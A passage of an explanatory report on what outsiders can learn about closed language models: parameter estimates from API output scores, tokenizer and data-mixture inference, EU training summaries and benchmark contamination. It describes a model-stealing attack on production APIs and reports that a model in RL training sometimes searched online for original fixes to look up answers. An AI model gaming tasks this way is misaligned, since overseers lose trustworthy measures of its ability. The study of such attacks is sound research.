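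The method assumes that the model ends with this kind of calculation, as most do, and that the interface reveals enough about the scores. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested it on six open models, and their width estimates were within one of the true value for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768 and found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. They then confirmed widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two closed OpenAI models, ada and babbage. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used the same principle to estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

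Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. OpenAI lists seven supported features for GPT-6 Astra, including streaming and web search but not output scores. It doesn't state that it withholds the scores, so the interface is worth checking. If the interface returns no scores, outsiders can't use this method to measure the model's width.

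Going from width to size takes another step. In a conventional dense layer, attention has four grids of width × width parameters. The rest of the layer first makes the list four times as long and then shortens it again, which takes as many parameters as eight more such grids. This gives a rule of thumb for dense models:

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

For MAI-Thinking-1, with 78 layers and a width of 6,656, the rule (12 × layers × width²) gives about 41 billion parameters. That is 20% more than the active count but 1/23 of the total. For gpt-oss-120b, with 36 layers and a width of 2,880, it gives 3.6 billion, which is 30% below the active count and 1/33 of the total.

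The rule's estimate is fairly close to the active count in both cases, but this is partly luck, because the rule doesn't include the number of experts each token uses. If MAI-Thinking-1 used 16 experts per token, its width and the estimate would stay the same, but the estimate would be 16% below the active count instead of 20% above it. Width is an even poorer guide to the total count. The largest of Microsoft AI's test designs has the same width and number of layers as the final model but 53 billion more parameters, because its experts are slightly larger.

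The rule also needs the number of layers, which outsiders can't get from the scores but can guess from similar models. MAI-Thinking-1's width is about 85 times its number of layers, and gpt-oss-120b's is 80 times. Applying gpt-oss-120b's ratio to MAI-Thinking-1 would give an estimate of 83 layers instead of 78, a much smaller error than ignoring the experts would cause.

### Whether two releases share a base model

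Developers often release several models with similar names, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. If the developer built both on the same base model, they have the same parameter count and layout, and a safety finding about one may carry over to the other. Releases can also share only their pretraining, since a developer can create a new base model by giving an existing pretrained model new mid-training on later text. This avoids repeating pretraining, the longest stage.

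Outsiders often look at knowledge cut-offs, the dates at which a model's training data end. Willison (2025) reports in *GPT-5.2* that OpenAI gave a cut-off of 30 September 2024 for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and 31 August 2025 for GPT-5.2. These dates suggest that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share a base model and that GPT-5.2 has a new one.

A shared training cut-off doesn't prove that two models are the same size, because a company can train models of different sizes on the same text. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the cut-off for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic sells as separate tiers. A later cut-off doesn't prove that a model has a new base built from scratch either, because the later text may have been added during mid-training. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra without saying which stage of training the date refers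 to.

Testing a model on dated events gives more detail than its stated cut-off date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that models often show several partial cut-offs, which correspond to different phases of training. Matching partial cut-offs in two releases are better evidence of a shared history than a single matching date.

Knowledge cut-off dates can still mislead. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that the effective cut-off can differ from the reported one and varies between sources within the training data, partly because new collections of web pages contain many old copies. A model trained to say "I don't know" more often may also appear to have an earlier cut-off than it does.

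Matching wrong answers are another kind of evidence that two models share parameters. Models with the same parameters often give the same wrong year for a bridge's opening, for example, while separately trained models rarely do. For each pair of models, Li took rare facts that both got wrong and calculated how often their wrong answers matched. Pairs from different companies typically scored near zero. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro scored 0.56, well above the 0.30 that Li treats as a sign of shared parameters. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 scored 0.89, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update made after pretraining.

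GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 scored below 0.10, which Li reads as a sign of retraining. This is hard to reconcile with their shared cut-off, which on its own suggests a common base model. OpenAI may have trained two models on the same text, or changed one base model so much that its guesses no longer match. Li acknowledges that the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Li's comparisons of successive GPT-5 versions also rest on only 11 to 48 shared errors. With 11, one matching answer gives a score of 0.09 and two give 0.18, so a single question can move a pair from "retrained" to "related". The test also produces apparent false alarms. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which come from different companies, scored 0.38 on 21 shared errors, which could be due to training on another model's output or to chance. A high score on several dozen shared errors is reasonable evidence that two models from the same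 company are related, but a low score is much weaker evidence that they are not.

### Leaks and executives' remarks

Someone inside the company may know the exact parameter count, which none of these methods can provide. But a number from a leak or an interview usually lacks the details needed to use it. A Microsoft executive could truthfully say that MAI-Thinking-1 has 35 billion parameters, counting only those active for each token, or a trillion, counting all of them. A remark that a new model is "twice as big" could refer to either count or to the amount of training data.

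A leaked document can be genuine but describe the wrong model, for example a test design like the 1,015-billion-parameter one in Microsoft AI's report. A leak that includes the layers, width and experts is more useful because readers can check the claimed total by adding up the parts, as in the table above. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but a match doesn't prove the leak is genuine, since someone could invent figures that add up.

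Agreement with an outside estimate is also weak support for a claimed parameter count. Li's revised range for GPT-5.5 is wide enough to fit claims of 2 trillion, 5 trillion or 14 trillion parameters.

The figure of 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 was an estimate from a paper, not a leak, but it spread on Twitter as though someone had discovered the model's size. After the replication, Li wrote on the forum that the method "currently ... cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". This removed the support for the figure but did not prove it wrong. OpenAI has not confirmed a size, and 9.7 trillion lies within Li's revised band, though above the one from Sturb and LawrenceC. A table of disclosures that includes such a figure should mark it as an estimate and record the method, the version of the paper and the full band.

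## Tokenizer, token count and data mixture

Developers disclose the number of training tokens more often than the data mixture, but the number is hard to interpret on its own. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens. According to News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai gives the same total for GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model from August 2026. The two models may still have learned from different amounts of text. The companies use different tokenizers, and Z.ai describes its collection as multimodal, so its total presumably includes images and video.

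### Byte-pair encoding

Most developers build their tokenizers by byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text. Each join, or merge, adds one entry to the vocabulary. Suppose the sample is "the hen then the other hen" and merges can't cross the spaces between words, shown here as slashes:

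| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | Text after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | t h e / h e n / t h e n / t h e / o t h e r / h e n |
| 1 | h + e | 6 | t he / he n / t he n / t he / o t he r / he n |
| 2 | t + he | 4 | the / he n / the n / the / o the r / he n |
| 3 | he + n | 2 | the / hen / the n / the / o the r / hen |

Three merges reduce 21 pieces to 9. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order. The word "hence" becomes "hen", "c" and "e". The word "then" becomes "the" and "n", even though "hen" is in the vocabulary, because the merge that made "the" came earlier.

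Tokenizers usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually three. OpenAI's o200k_base, the tokenizer that Microsoft AI uses, adds nearly 200,000 merges to the 256 possible bytes.

Strings that are common in the sample used to build a tokenizer get tokens of their own, so text unlike the sample takes more tokens. In the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*, a request for a train ticket to Tokyo takes 13 tokens in English. The French version takes 19 with GPT-4's tokenizer and 15 with GPT-5's. If this sentence is typical, a developer that switched from the older tokenizer to the newer one could train on the same French text and report about a fifth fewer tokens.

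### Loss per token and bits per byte

Different tokenizers also make it harder to compare how well two models predict text. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0 nats if that probability was 100%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 2.0 if it was about 13.5%. A lower average loss is better.

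Microsoft AI chose its model design and data mixture largely by comparing losses on nearly 40 private test sets. It could compare these losses directly because all the models it tested had the same tokenizer. With different tokenizers, a model that cuts text into longer tokens has fewer predictions to make, but each is harder. The remedy is to add up the loss over a whole text and divide by the text's length in bytes, which does not depend on the tokenizer:

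bits per byte = (number of tokens × loss in nats) ÷ (number of bytes × 0.693)

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2 and converts nats to bits. Here are two models tested on the same 1,000 bytes of text:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Total loss (nats) | 500 | 480 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Model B predicts the text better, although its loss per token is 20% higher. Comparing only the losses per token would therefore rank the models incorrectly.

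The comparison works only if both models read the same text, because bytes per character vary between languages. It also requires the probabilities each model assigned to the actual tokens, which outsiders can get mainly for open-weight models.

### Who publishes a tokenizer

OpenAI publishes the o200k_base tokenizer, so Microsoft AI could reuse it. OpenAI also publishes the extended version used in its gpt-oss models, which has 201,088 entries, 1,069 more than the original. Any usable open-weight release has to include its tokenizer, because the parameters are useless without a way to convert text into the token IDs the model was trained on.

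Developers of closed models can withhold the tokenizer. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic let programmers count the tokens in a text through its API but did not publish the tokenizer that produced the count. Programmers could use the count to predict a bill, but not to see where one token ends and the next begins or to find the order of the merges.

### Merge order as evidence about data

The order of a tokenizer's merges contains information about its training text, and Hayase and colleagues (2024) showed how to extract it. Each merge joins the pair that was most frequent in the training text at that step. An outsider can count the same pairs in samples of English, French, code and so on, and work out which proportions would have produced the observed order.

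Take a tokenizer trained only on English and code, with an unknown share *x* of English. Suppose that, in every 1,000 pairs, "t" followed by "h" occurs 30 times in English and 5 times in code, while two spaces in a row occur 10 times in English and 20 times in code. (These figures are invented.) If the tokenizer merged "th" before the two spaces, then "th" was at least as common in the combined text:

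30*x* + 5(1 − *x*) ≥ 10*x* + 20(1 − *x*)

This gives *x* ≥ 3/7, so the text was at least 43% English. Another merge might show that it was at most 50% English. A tokenizer with thousands of merges gives very many such limits, which together can narrow the range considerably.

A tokenizer reflects the text it was trained on, which a developer may choose quite differently from the model's training data. For example, the developer can add extra foreign-language text to the tokenizer's training set so that speakers of other languages don't need far more tokens than English speakers. Developers also tend to keep a tokenizer for years while their data change, and some borrow one from another company.

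MAI-Thinking-1 is a good test case because mixtures are available for both its tokenizer and its pretraining data. Hayase and colleagues estimated that about 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer, o200k_base, was in languages other than English. In Microsoft AI's pretraining data, the general multilingual category makes up 1.6%. Other categories also contain some foreign-language text, but too little is known about it to account for the difference. There is no reason to expect the two figures to match, because the tokenizer's merge order is evidence about a choice OpenAI made by 2024, two years before Microsoft AI published its model.

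### The identification of Ox Alpha

Even a secret tokenizer can help outsiders identify a model's developer. Interfaces usually report how many tokens each request used, so an outsider can send chosen strings and compare the counts with those of known tokenizers. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, February 2026) described this test for an anonymous model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. He warned that the test could identify a family of tokenizers but not a particular model, because successive models from one developer often share a tokenizer. Pony Alpha turned out to be Z.ai's GLM-5.

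Another anonymous model, Ox Alpha, appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026. A developer known as unclecode sent it nine probes, and it matched Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on six, including all four that used token counts. No other company's best candidate matched more than two of those four, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026). The developer noted that a match was evidence of shared infrastructure but didn't prove identity.

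Other people used the same kind of evidence and reached the wrong answer. tbreak, a technology site, reported that a tokenizer analysis by the researcher Robert Lukoszko matched Microsoft's models and ruled out the leading Chinese developers. Another reading was that Ox Alpha used cl100k_base, an older OpenAI tokenizer. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* treated this as evidence against a Chinese developer and noted that speculation had moved to Microsoft's next MAI model. Then Z.ai confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash and released its parameters, as TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported. (Zhipu is Z.ai's former name.)

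The mistake may have happened because tokenizers share parts. Before merging anything, a tokenizer splits text into chunks by a fixed rule about spaces, digits and punctuation, and several developers have copied this rule from cl100k_base. Probes that depend mostly on the rule would therefore match many tokenizers. The case for Microsoft was weak anyway, because Microsoft AI had already reported in June that MAI-Thinking-1 uses o200k_base.

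The tokenizer helped identify Ox Alpha's developer, but only when someone compared several candidates and did not rule any out on a single reading. Rare words and less common languages make better probes than ordinary English, because candidate tokenizers are more likely to split them differently.

### Microsoft AI's data mixture

A token count becomes much more informative when the developer also explains where the tokens came from. Microsoft AI gives this breakdown of the pretraining data for MAI-Thinking-1:

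| Kind of source | Share of training | Training tokens (trillions) | Unique tokens (trillions) | Average times seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 54.6% | 16.4 | 7.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and technology | 15.8% | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 5.4% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 3.1% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.65 |
| PDFs | 4.7% | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| Web text | 14.9% | 4.5 | 8.1 | 0.55 |
| Other multilingual text | 1.6% | 0.5 | 8.1 | 0.06 |
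| Total | 100% | 30.0 | 29.2 | 1.03 |

Unique tokens are those left after the company removed duplicates. Training tokens are all the tokens the model processed, including repeats. Dividing training tokens by unique tokens gives the average number of times the model processed each unique token. The published averages come from unrounded figures, so dividing the rounded ones gives slightly different results in some rows.

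Microsoft AI trained the model on each token of code a little more than twice on average, and repeated science and technology about as often. It had far less mathematics, only about 1% of its unique tokens, so it repeated this data more than five times, which raised mathematics' share of training to 5.4%. Books and journals were also scarce, but the company used them fewer than two times on average. It limited any single dataset to eight repetitions, because models gain less from each additional repetition and can start to memorize the text.

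The remaining sources were plentiful, and the company used only part of them. It trained the model on at most about half of the PDFs and general web text. It used at most 6% of the multilingual text (last row), although there was as much of it as web text.

At least 12.5 trillion of the 29.2 trillion unique tokens went unused, and repeats of code, science, mathematics and books replaced them. The average of 1.03 in the bottom row therefore does not mean that the model trained on the whole collection about once. A developer that disclosed only "30 trillion tokens" could have used 30 trillion different tokens or repeated a much smaller collection many times.

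The shares also depend on how Microsoft AI sorted the data. It put each dataset in the first row that fitted, from top to bottom, so a collection of physics papers in French counts as science, not multilingual text. "Web text" likewise excludes web pages about mathematics and science. When two datasets contained near-copies of the same document, the company kept it only in the dataset it ranked higher. A different ranking could therefore move text from one category to another.

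A source's share of training tokens doesn't measure how much information it contributes. Microsoft AI trained on Wikipedia's raw markup, which is about three times as long as the cleaned text, because this gave better results. Two developers could therefore use the same Wikipedia articles and report very different amounts of text.

The table is also an unreliable guide to the company's priorities. To compare candidate mixtures, Microsoft AI combined its test losses into one score, with half the weight on coding, 17.5% each on mathematics and on science and technology, 10% on general knowledge and 5% on multilingual text. Mathematics has the same weight as science and technology but a third of its share of training tokens, because the company didn't have enough mathematics data to use more without a great deal of repetition.

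The table covers pretraining only. Mid-training added 3.55 trillion tokens, of which 55% were code, 35% science and mathematics, and 10% everything else. The combined figures are:

| | Pretraining (trillions) | Mid-training (trillions) | Combined (trillions) | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 16.4 | 1.95 | 18.35 | 54.7% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 6.3 | 1.24 | 7.54 | 22.5% |
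| Everything else | 7.3 | 0.36 | 7.66 | 22.8% |
| Total | 30.0 | 3.55 | 33.55 | 100% |

Mid-training barely changed the overall mixture because it was much shorter than pretraining. It added no unique tokens, since Microsoft AI selected all of the material from the better parts of its pretraining collection. The combined shares don't show the order of training, which matters because the model saw this more technical selection last, just before reinforcement learning.

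### When small experiments mislead

An outsider might try to work out a hidden data mixture by training small models on several possible mixtures and seeing which one produces the same strengths and weaknesses as the closed model. Microsoft AI's experience suggests that this could easily give the wrong answer.

While working on an earlier generation of models, Microsoft AI prepared two mixtures of the same sources. One was about half code, and the other gave much more weight to science and technology. At 5 billion active parameters, the model trained on the science-heavy mixture did better on a private science test, as the company expected. Microsoft AI then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens, changing only the proportions. The science-heavy model led on the science test at first, but the code-heavy model overtook it around the middle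 of training and stayed ahead.

Microsoft AI traced the probable cause to two sources with good scientific content but many near-duplicates and little variety. They made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture (roughly 2.4 trillion tokens) and 0.3% of the code-heavy one (roughly 60 billion). A small model could keep learning from them, but a larger one may have already learned all it could from them. The company presents this as a hypothesis based on the loss curves for individual sources.

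Small experiments could mislead an outsider about a closed model's data mixture. If science-heavy data produced the best science scores in those experiments, the outsider would naturally guess that a large closed model that was strong in science had also learned from science-heavy data. Here, however, the better large model came from the code-heavy mixture. The outsider would also have had to use their own collection of scientific text, with different duplicates, and in this case the duplicates may have decided the result.

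This was one pair of mixtures, and small experiments aren't always wrong. When Microsoft AI chose the final mixture for MAI-Thinking-1, it retrained the most promising candidates with about 2.8 times as much computation, and the best one remained the best. But the company had the actual data, had trained several thousand small models, and could check the answer at a larger scale, while an outsider has only the closed model's scores.

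Those scores may also fit several mixtures equally well. Microsoft AI's small models did better on a test of graduate-level physics when trained on more PDFs, more scientific web pages, or more mathematical ones, so a strong physics score could reflect more of any of the three. At best, an outsider can say that a model probably saw a lot of some kind of material, and even that is uncertain if the developer also trained the skill through reinforcement learning.

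### The European summaries

OpenAI's EU summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 follow the same template:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the summary | 2 September 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| Text | more than 10 trillion tokens | more than 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | more than 1 billion | more than 1 billion |
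| Audio and video | more than 1 million hours of each | not applicable |
| Public sources named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Commercial licences | "Other": partnerships that may include archives | yes |
| Company's web crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
| User data | from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | from feedback and from users who allow it |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, and unnamed internal and third-party models | unnamed, including unreleased Anthropic models |
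| Other sources | material created by OpenAI and its vendors | acquired physical texts |

Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages that many developers use. GitHub hosts code, and Hugging Face hosts datasets and models. Under the template, companies are asked to list the most relevant domain names they crawled, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names any website. OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources. Anthropic lists technical documentation, reference sites, mathematics sites and a few others, and says some of the addresses end in .com, .org and .net.

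Both companies confirm that they used synthetic data, which is text or other material generated by AI models. OpenAI also names three of the models and lists the purposes for which its specialized models may have produced examples, including reasoning, coding and safety. Neither company says how much synthetic data it used. This omission makes it hard to compare their training data with that of MAI-Thinking-1, because Microsoft AI chose not to use any synthetic text in pretraining and tried to remove AI-written pages from its web data.

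Some entries are hard to interpret. OpenAI gives "approximately March 2013 – May 2026" as the period of its web crawling, but the company was founded in 2015. The earliest pages may have come from someone else's crawl, or the dates may refer to when the pages first appeared.

The token ranges also have an undefined unit, since neither company names the tokenizer it used to count tokens. The companies don't break the total down by training stage either. Anthropic's description of its text includes prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning, so an outsider can't treat "more than 10 trillion" as a lower limit on pretraining alone.

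Outsiders can recover very little of the mixture from these disclosures. The summaries show only that certain kinds of material were present. Microsoft AI's 30 trillion tokens, with 54.6% code, would fall in the top range for text, and so would a hypothetical collection of 11 trillion tokens with 5% code. Both developers could truthfully write that their data included "source code". An outsider could not use the summaries to tell the two mixtures apart, or to learn how often either developer repeated any of the material.

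*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between descriptions of training data and access to the data. The European summaries are descriptions, which Shen and colleagues consider extremely difficult to verify from the trained model alone. Omissions are particularly hard to detect, because an outsider can look for signs of a book they suspect was used but can't search for a dataset they have never heard of.

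Membership tests, the main way to look for such signs, try to determine whether a particular document was in the training data. They often check whether the model predicts the document unusually well compared with similar text it can't have seen. With a closed model, an outsider may have to ask the model to continue the document and compare the result with the original. A failure to reproduce the wording proves little because, as Shen and colleagues point out, a model can memorize text without repeating it on request. If the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, that is good evidence that the passage was somewhere in its training data, though it may have come from a copy or a long quotation elsewhere. That may be all a copyright claimant needs to show. But even a perfect test would establish only that one document was present. To estimate the mixture, an outsider would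 have to test a representative sample of everything the developer might have used, including licensed archives and synthetic text that nobody outside the company has seen.

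## Decontamination of benchmarks and RL tasks

Outsiders have two kinds of evidence about whether a closed model was trained on test problems: the developer's disclosures about decontamination and indirect tests of the finished model.

### Three kinds of leak

The best-known leak is through pretraining data, which can include the many public copies of benchmark problems. In Microsoft AI's experiments, data meant to improve programming also raised scores on tests of obscure general knowledge, presumably because public code projects contain copies of those tests.

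Test problems can also turn up among the RL tasks, word for word or rewritten. Microsoft AI built its science and mathematics tasks from textbooks, academic PDFs, forum discussions, competition archives and vendor material. Some benchmarks come from the same kinds of sources, including AIME, which consists of past competition problems.

A developer can also tune a model towards a benchmark's format without using any of its problems. Some mathematics tests count an answer only if it is written in a particular notation, so a model that has practised the notation scores higher than an equally able one that hasn't. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 on software tasks with the same two tools that it later provided for SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, which use real problems from public code projects. It did no targeted training for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line.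 The model scored 6.1 points below Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified and 13.1 points below it on Terminal-Bench. The wider gap on Terminal-Bench is consistent with a benefit from practising the format, but the two benchmarks also test different skills.

Leaks through RL tasks are the hardest to detect. In pretraining, the model learns to predict every token of a leaked problem, so it may later be able to recite the problem, which outsiders can test for. In RL, the problem is only the input, and the reward depends on the answer. If the answer is 237, training rewards any attempt that ends in 237, including a lucky guess after faulty reasoning. The model can therefore get much better at solving a leaked problem without getting any better at reciting it.

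Leaking benchmark problems into RL training also helps with some problems more than others. Microsoft AI first had the model attempt each problem 16 times and dropped the problem unless 5% to 80% of the attempts succeeded. It then collected the full 128 attempts and trained on the problem only if 10% to 80% of them succeeded. Under such rules, a leaked problem has no effect if the model almost never solves it, and no further effect once the model nearly always does. The gain is on problems the model could already solve some of the time, so it looks like ordinary improvement.

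### How far a leak moves a score

Suppose 20% of a benchmark's problems leaked and the model solves 95% of those. On the other 80% it solves 60%, which is its true level. The developer would report:

0.20 × 95 + 0.80 × 60 = 19 + 48 = 67%

An increase of seven points is enough to put this model ahead of a rival that scored 64% without any leak.

Someone who knows what share of the problems leaked can calculate the true score from the reported one, but the result depends heavily on that share. A reported 67% would mean a true score of about 64% if 10% of the problems had leaked, and 55% if 30% had.

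The calculation also assumes that the leaked problems are no easier than the others, but old, widely copied problems may well be. If the model would have solved 80% of the leaked problems anyway, its true score on the whole benchmark would be 64%, and the leak would have added three points instead of seven.

Leaks are harder to detect when scores are already high, because they have less room to raise them. Microsoft AI reports 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 94.5% on AIME 2026. It stopped collecting web pages in September 2025 and public code in June 2025, both before the 2026 competition, but its books and journals run to March 2026, and the published dates don't cover the RL tasks. The 2.5-point drop is less than one of the 30 problems. Such a small drop is mildly reassuring, but a slightly harder 2026 competition or a small leak of the 2025 problems would produce the same result.

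### Microsoft AI's filters

Microsoft AI excluded the dataset site huggingface.co and its mirrors from pretraining. It also searched all its sources for near-copies of test material, comparing 20-grams (runs of 20 consecutive units of text, such as words or tokens) with a similarity threshold of 80%.

For code, the company also removed programming problems that it used in evaluations or in its own reasoning training, as well as the pull requests behind SWE-Bench Verified. That benchmark is built on real pull requests (proposed changes to a code project), so the originals contain solutions.

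For RL tasks in science, mathematics and competition programming, Microsoft AI used three filters in turn:

- An exact filter computes a hash of each question, which is a short code derived from the text. Identical questions have identical hashes.
- A lexical filter cuts each question into short overlapping strings of characters and estimates what share of the strings two questions have in common. The technique for doing this quickly is called MinHash.
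- An embedding filter uses a small model to turn each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists.

Besides the benchmarks it reports in these fields, the company checked the tasks against some private tests of its own.

Microsoft AI doesn't give the thresholds for the lexical and embedding filters, or say how many tasks any of the three filters removed. It says it tuned the filters to keep as much data as possible "while ensuring strict exclusion of any benchmark leakage". These aims conflict, because a stricter threshold removes more legitimate problems along with more leaked ones. An outsider would need the thresholds to know how the company balanced them.

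The account of the software-engineering tasks has a larger gap. Microsoft AI started with 102 million public pull requests and ended with 265,617 verified tasks from 94,044 code projects. The filtering stages it lists check, for example, that each change was accepted, that it addressed a reported issue and that its tests work. None of the listed stages removes pull requests used in SWE-Bench Verified or SWE-Bench Pro. The company may have removed them without mentioning it, since it removed benchmark material from the pretraining data. But all 500 SWE-Bench Verified tasks would make up only 0.2% of the collection, so they would be easy to overlook if they were included. The company reports a score of 73.5% on that benchmark.

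Microsoft AI does describe how it kept the model from looking up solutions while it worked on these tasks. The model sometimes looked for the original pull request online or for the later fix in a project's stored history, so the company restricted internet access and erased the later history. Until its maintainers fixed the problem, SWE-Bench's project histories also contained later fixes, so a model could find an answer during the test even if its training data were clean.

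### How a rewritten problem gets through

Small changes defeat a 20-gram filter. A 60-word problem contains 41 runs of 20 consecutive words. Changing one word in the middle alters 20 of those runs and leaves 21 (51%), which is below an 80% threshold. Changing the 20th and 40th words leaves one run intact (about 2%).

Even an exact copy of a test problem can pass a filter that compares whole pages. A 600-word page that contains a 60-word problem verbatim shares only 41 of its 581 runs of 20 words, or 7%, with the problem. Microsoft AI's description doesn't make clear whether the company measured similarity against the test problem or the whole document.

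The RL filters work on single questions, so surrounding text is less of a problem for them, but rewritten questions are still a problem. The table compares an invented test problem with three others that might appear among the RL tasks. For each pair, the last column gives the share of all five-character strings in either problem that appear in both.

| Problem | Answer | Same hash | Shared strings |
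|---|---|---|---|
| Find the number of positive divisors of 2025 (the test problem) | 15 | yes | 100% |
| How many positive divisors does 2025 have? | 15 | no | 26% |
| A rectangle with whole-number sides has area 2025. How many lengths can its base have? | 15 | no | 3% |
| Find the number of positive divisors of 2026 | 4 | no | 95% |

A lexical filter with an 80% threshold would remove the last problem, which doesn't have the test answer, and keep the two rewritten versions that do. An embedding filter would probably catch the plain rewording but might miss the rectangle version, which looks like a geometry problem although its solution is the same. Lowering the embedding filter's threshold enough to catch it would also remove many ordinary problems about divisors.

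Developers routinely rewrite problems for legitimate reasons when preparing RL tasks. In Microsoft AI's science and mathematics collection, 33.3% of the problems started as proofs and 10.6% as multiple-choice questions. The company used language models to convert most of these into questions with short answers that a program or another model can check. If it ran the decontamination filters only after this step, they could have missed a multiple-choice benchmark question because its wording had changed.

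### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

The clearest published case of a pretraining leak concerns Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) investigated why RL raised Qwen's scores on standard mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or wrong, as *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) and other studies had found. The same training did little or nothing for Meta's Llama 3.1. A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so any lasting improvement has to come from something the model could already do or had already memorized.

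Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Qwen might have memorized the test problems in pretraining, or it might be so good at mathematics that even useless training brought out more of its ability. To test for memorization, they gave each model the first part of a problem and checked whether it could write the rest word for word. Given only the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, about when 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect *n*th power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama wrote a different question and answered that.

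The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60%:

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

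Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of each question, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which appeared after the Qwen models, it answered 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. This pattern is hard to explain unless the MATH-500 questions leaked into Qwen's training data, because a model can't reason its way to the exact wording of a question it has never seen. Minerva Math dates from 2022 but shows almost no sign of memorization, so a benchmark's age alone is a poor guide to contamination.

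A few exact completions are weak evidence that a model was trained on a benchmark. When Wu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Llama reproduced the rest exactly for three of the 30 problems (10%) and Qwen2.5-Math-7B for five (16.7%). Neither model is likely to have seen these problems, but competition problems often end in stock phrases that a model can guess. Testers should therefore hide a substantial part of each problem and compare the completion rate with the rates for newer problems and for another company's model.

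It is less certain that the leak explains the gains from random rewards. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions, which Qwen could not have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these with different rewards. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable without reliably improving the model, and inverted rewards, which reward wrong answers, quickly made it worse. They conclude that random rewards help only when the model has memorized answers to retrieve.

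But besides being new, the arithmetic problems require a long, accurate calculation, while MATH-500 contains word problems in algebra, geometry and other subjects. Random rewards might strengthen some general habit that helps with word problems but not with calculation, so new problems in the style of MATH-500 would make a better comparison. The study also found that the model's answers before and after RL resembled each other more closely on MATH-500 than on the arithmetic, which is further evidence for retrieval.

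Wu and colleagues also found that format accounts for much of Qwen's apparent improvement on MATH-500. Chat models receive each message inside a template of fixed markers. The Qwen base models had not learned this template and did much worse when the researchers used it. In a hypothetical case, a base model scores 70% on plain questions and 50% with the template, and RL with the template brings it back to 70%. Testing only with the template would show a 20-point gain, although the model solves no more problems than it could at the start. The safest baseline for a claimed RL gain is therefore the starting model's best score in any reasonable format.

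### Detecting leaks from RL

Asking a model to complete the text of a problem is unlikely to reveal that the problem was used in RL, because RL doesn't train the model to write the problem. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked instead for a narrowing in the ways a model solves a problem. RL tends to cause this narrowing, so a model trained on a particular problem may have difficulty solving it in any way other than the one that earned the reward.

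Their method, Self-Critique, measures this through entropy, which is how undecided the model is about its next token:

entropy = −Σ *p* × ln *p*

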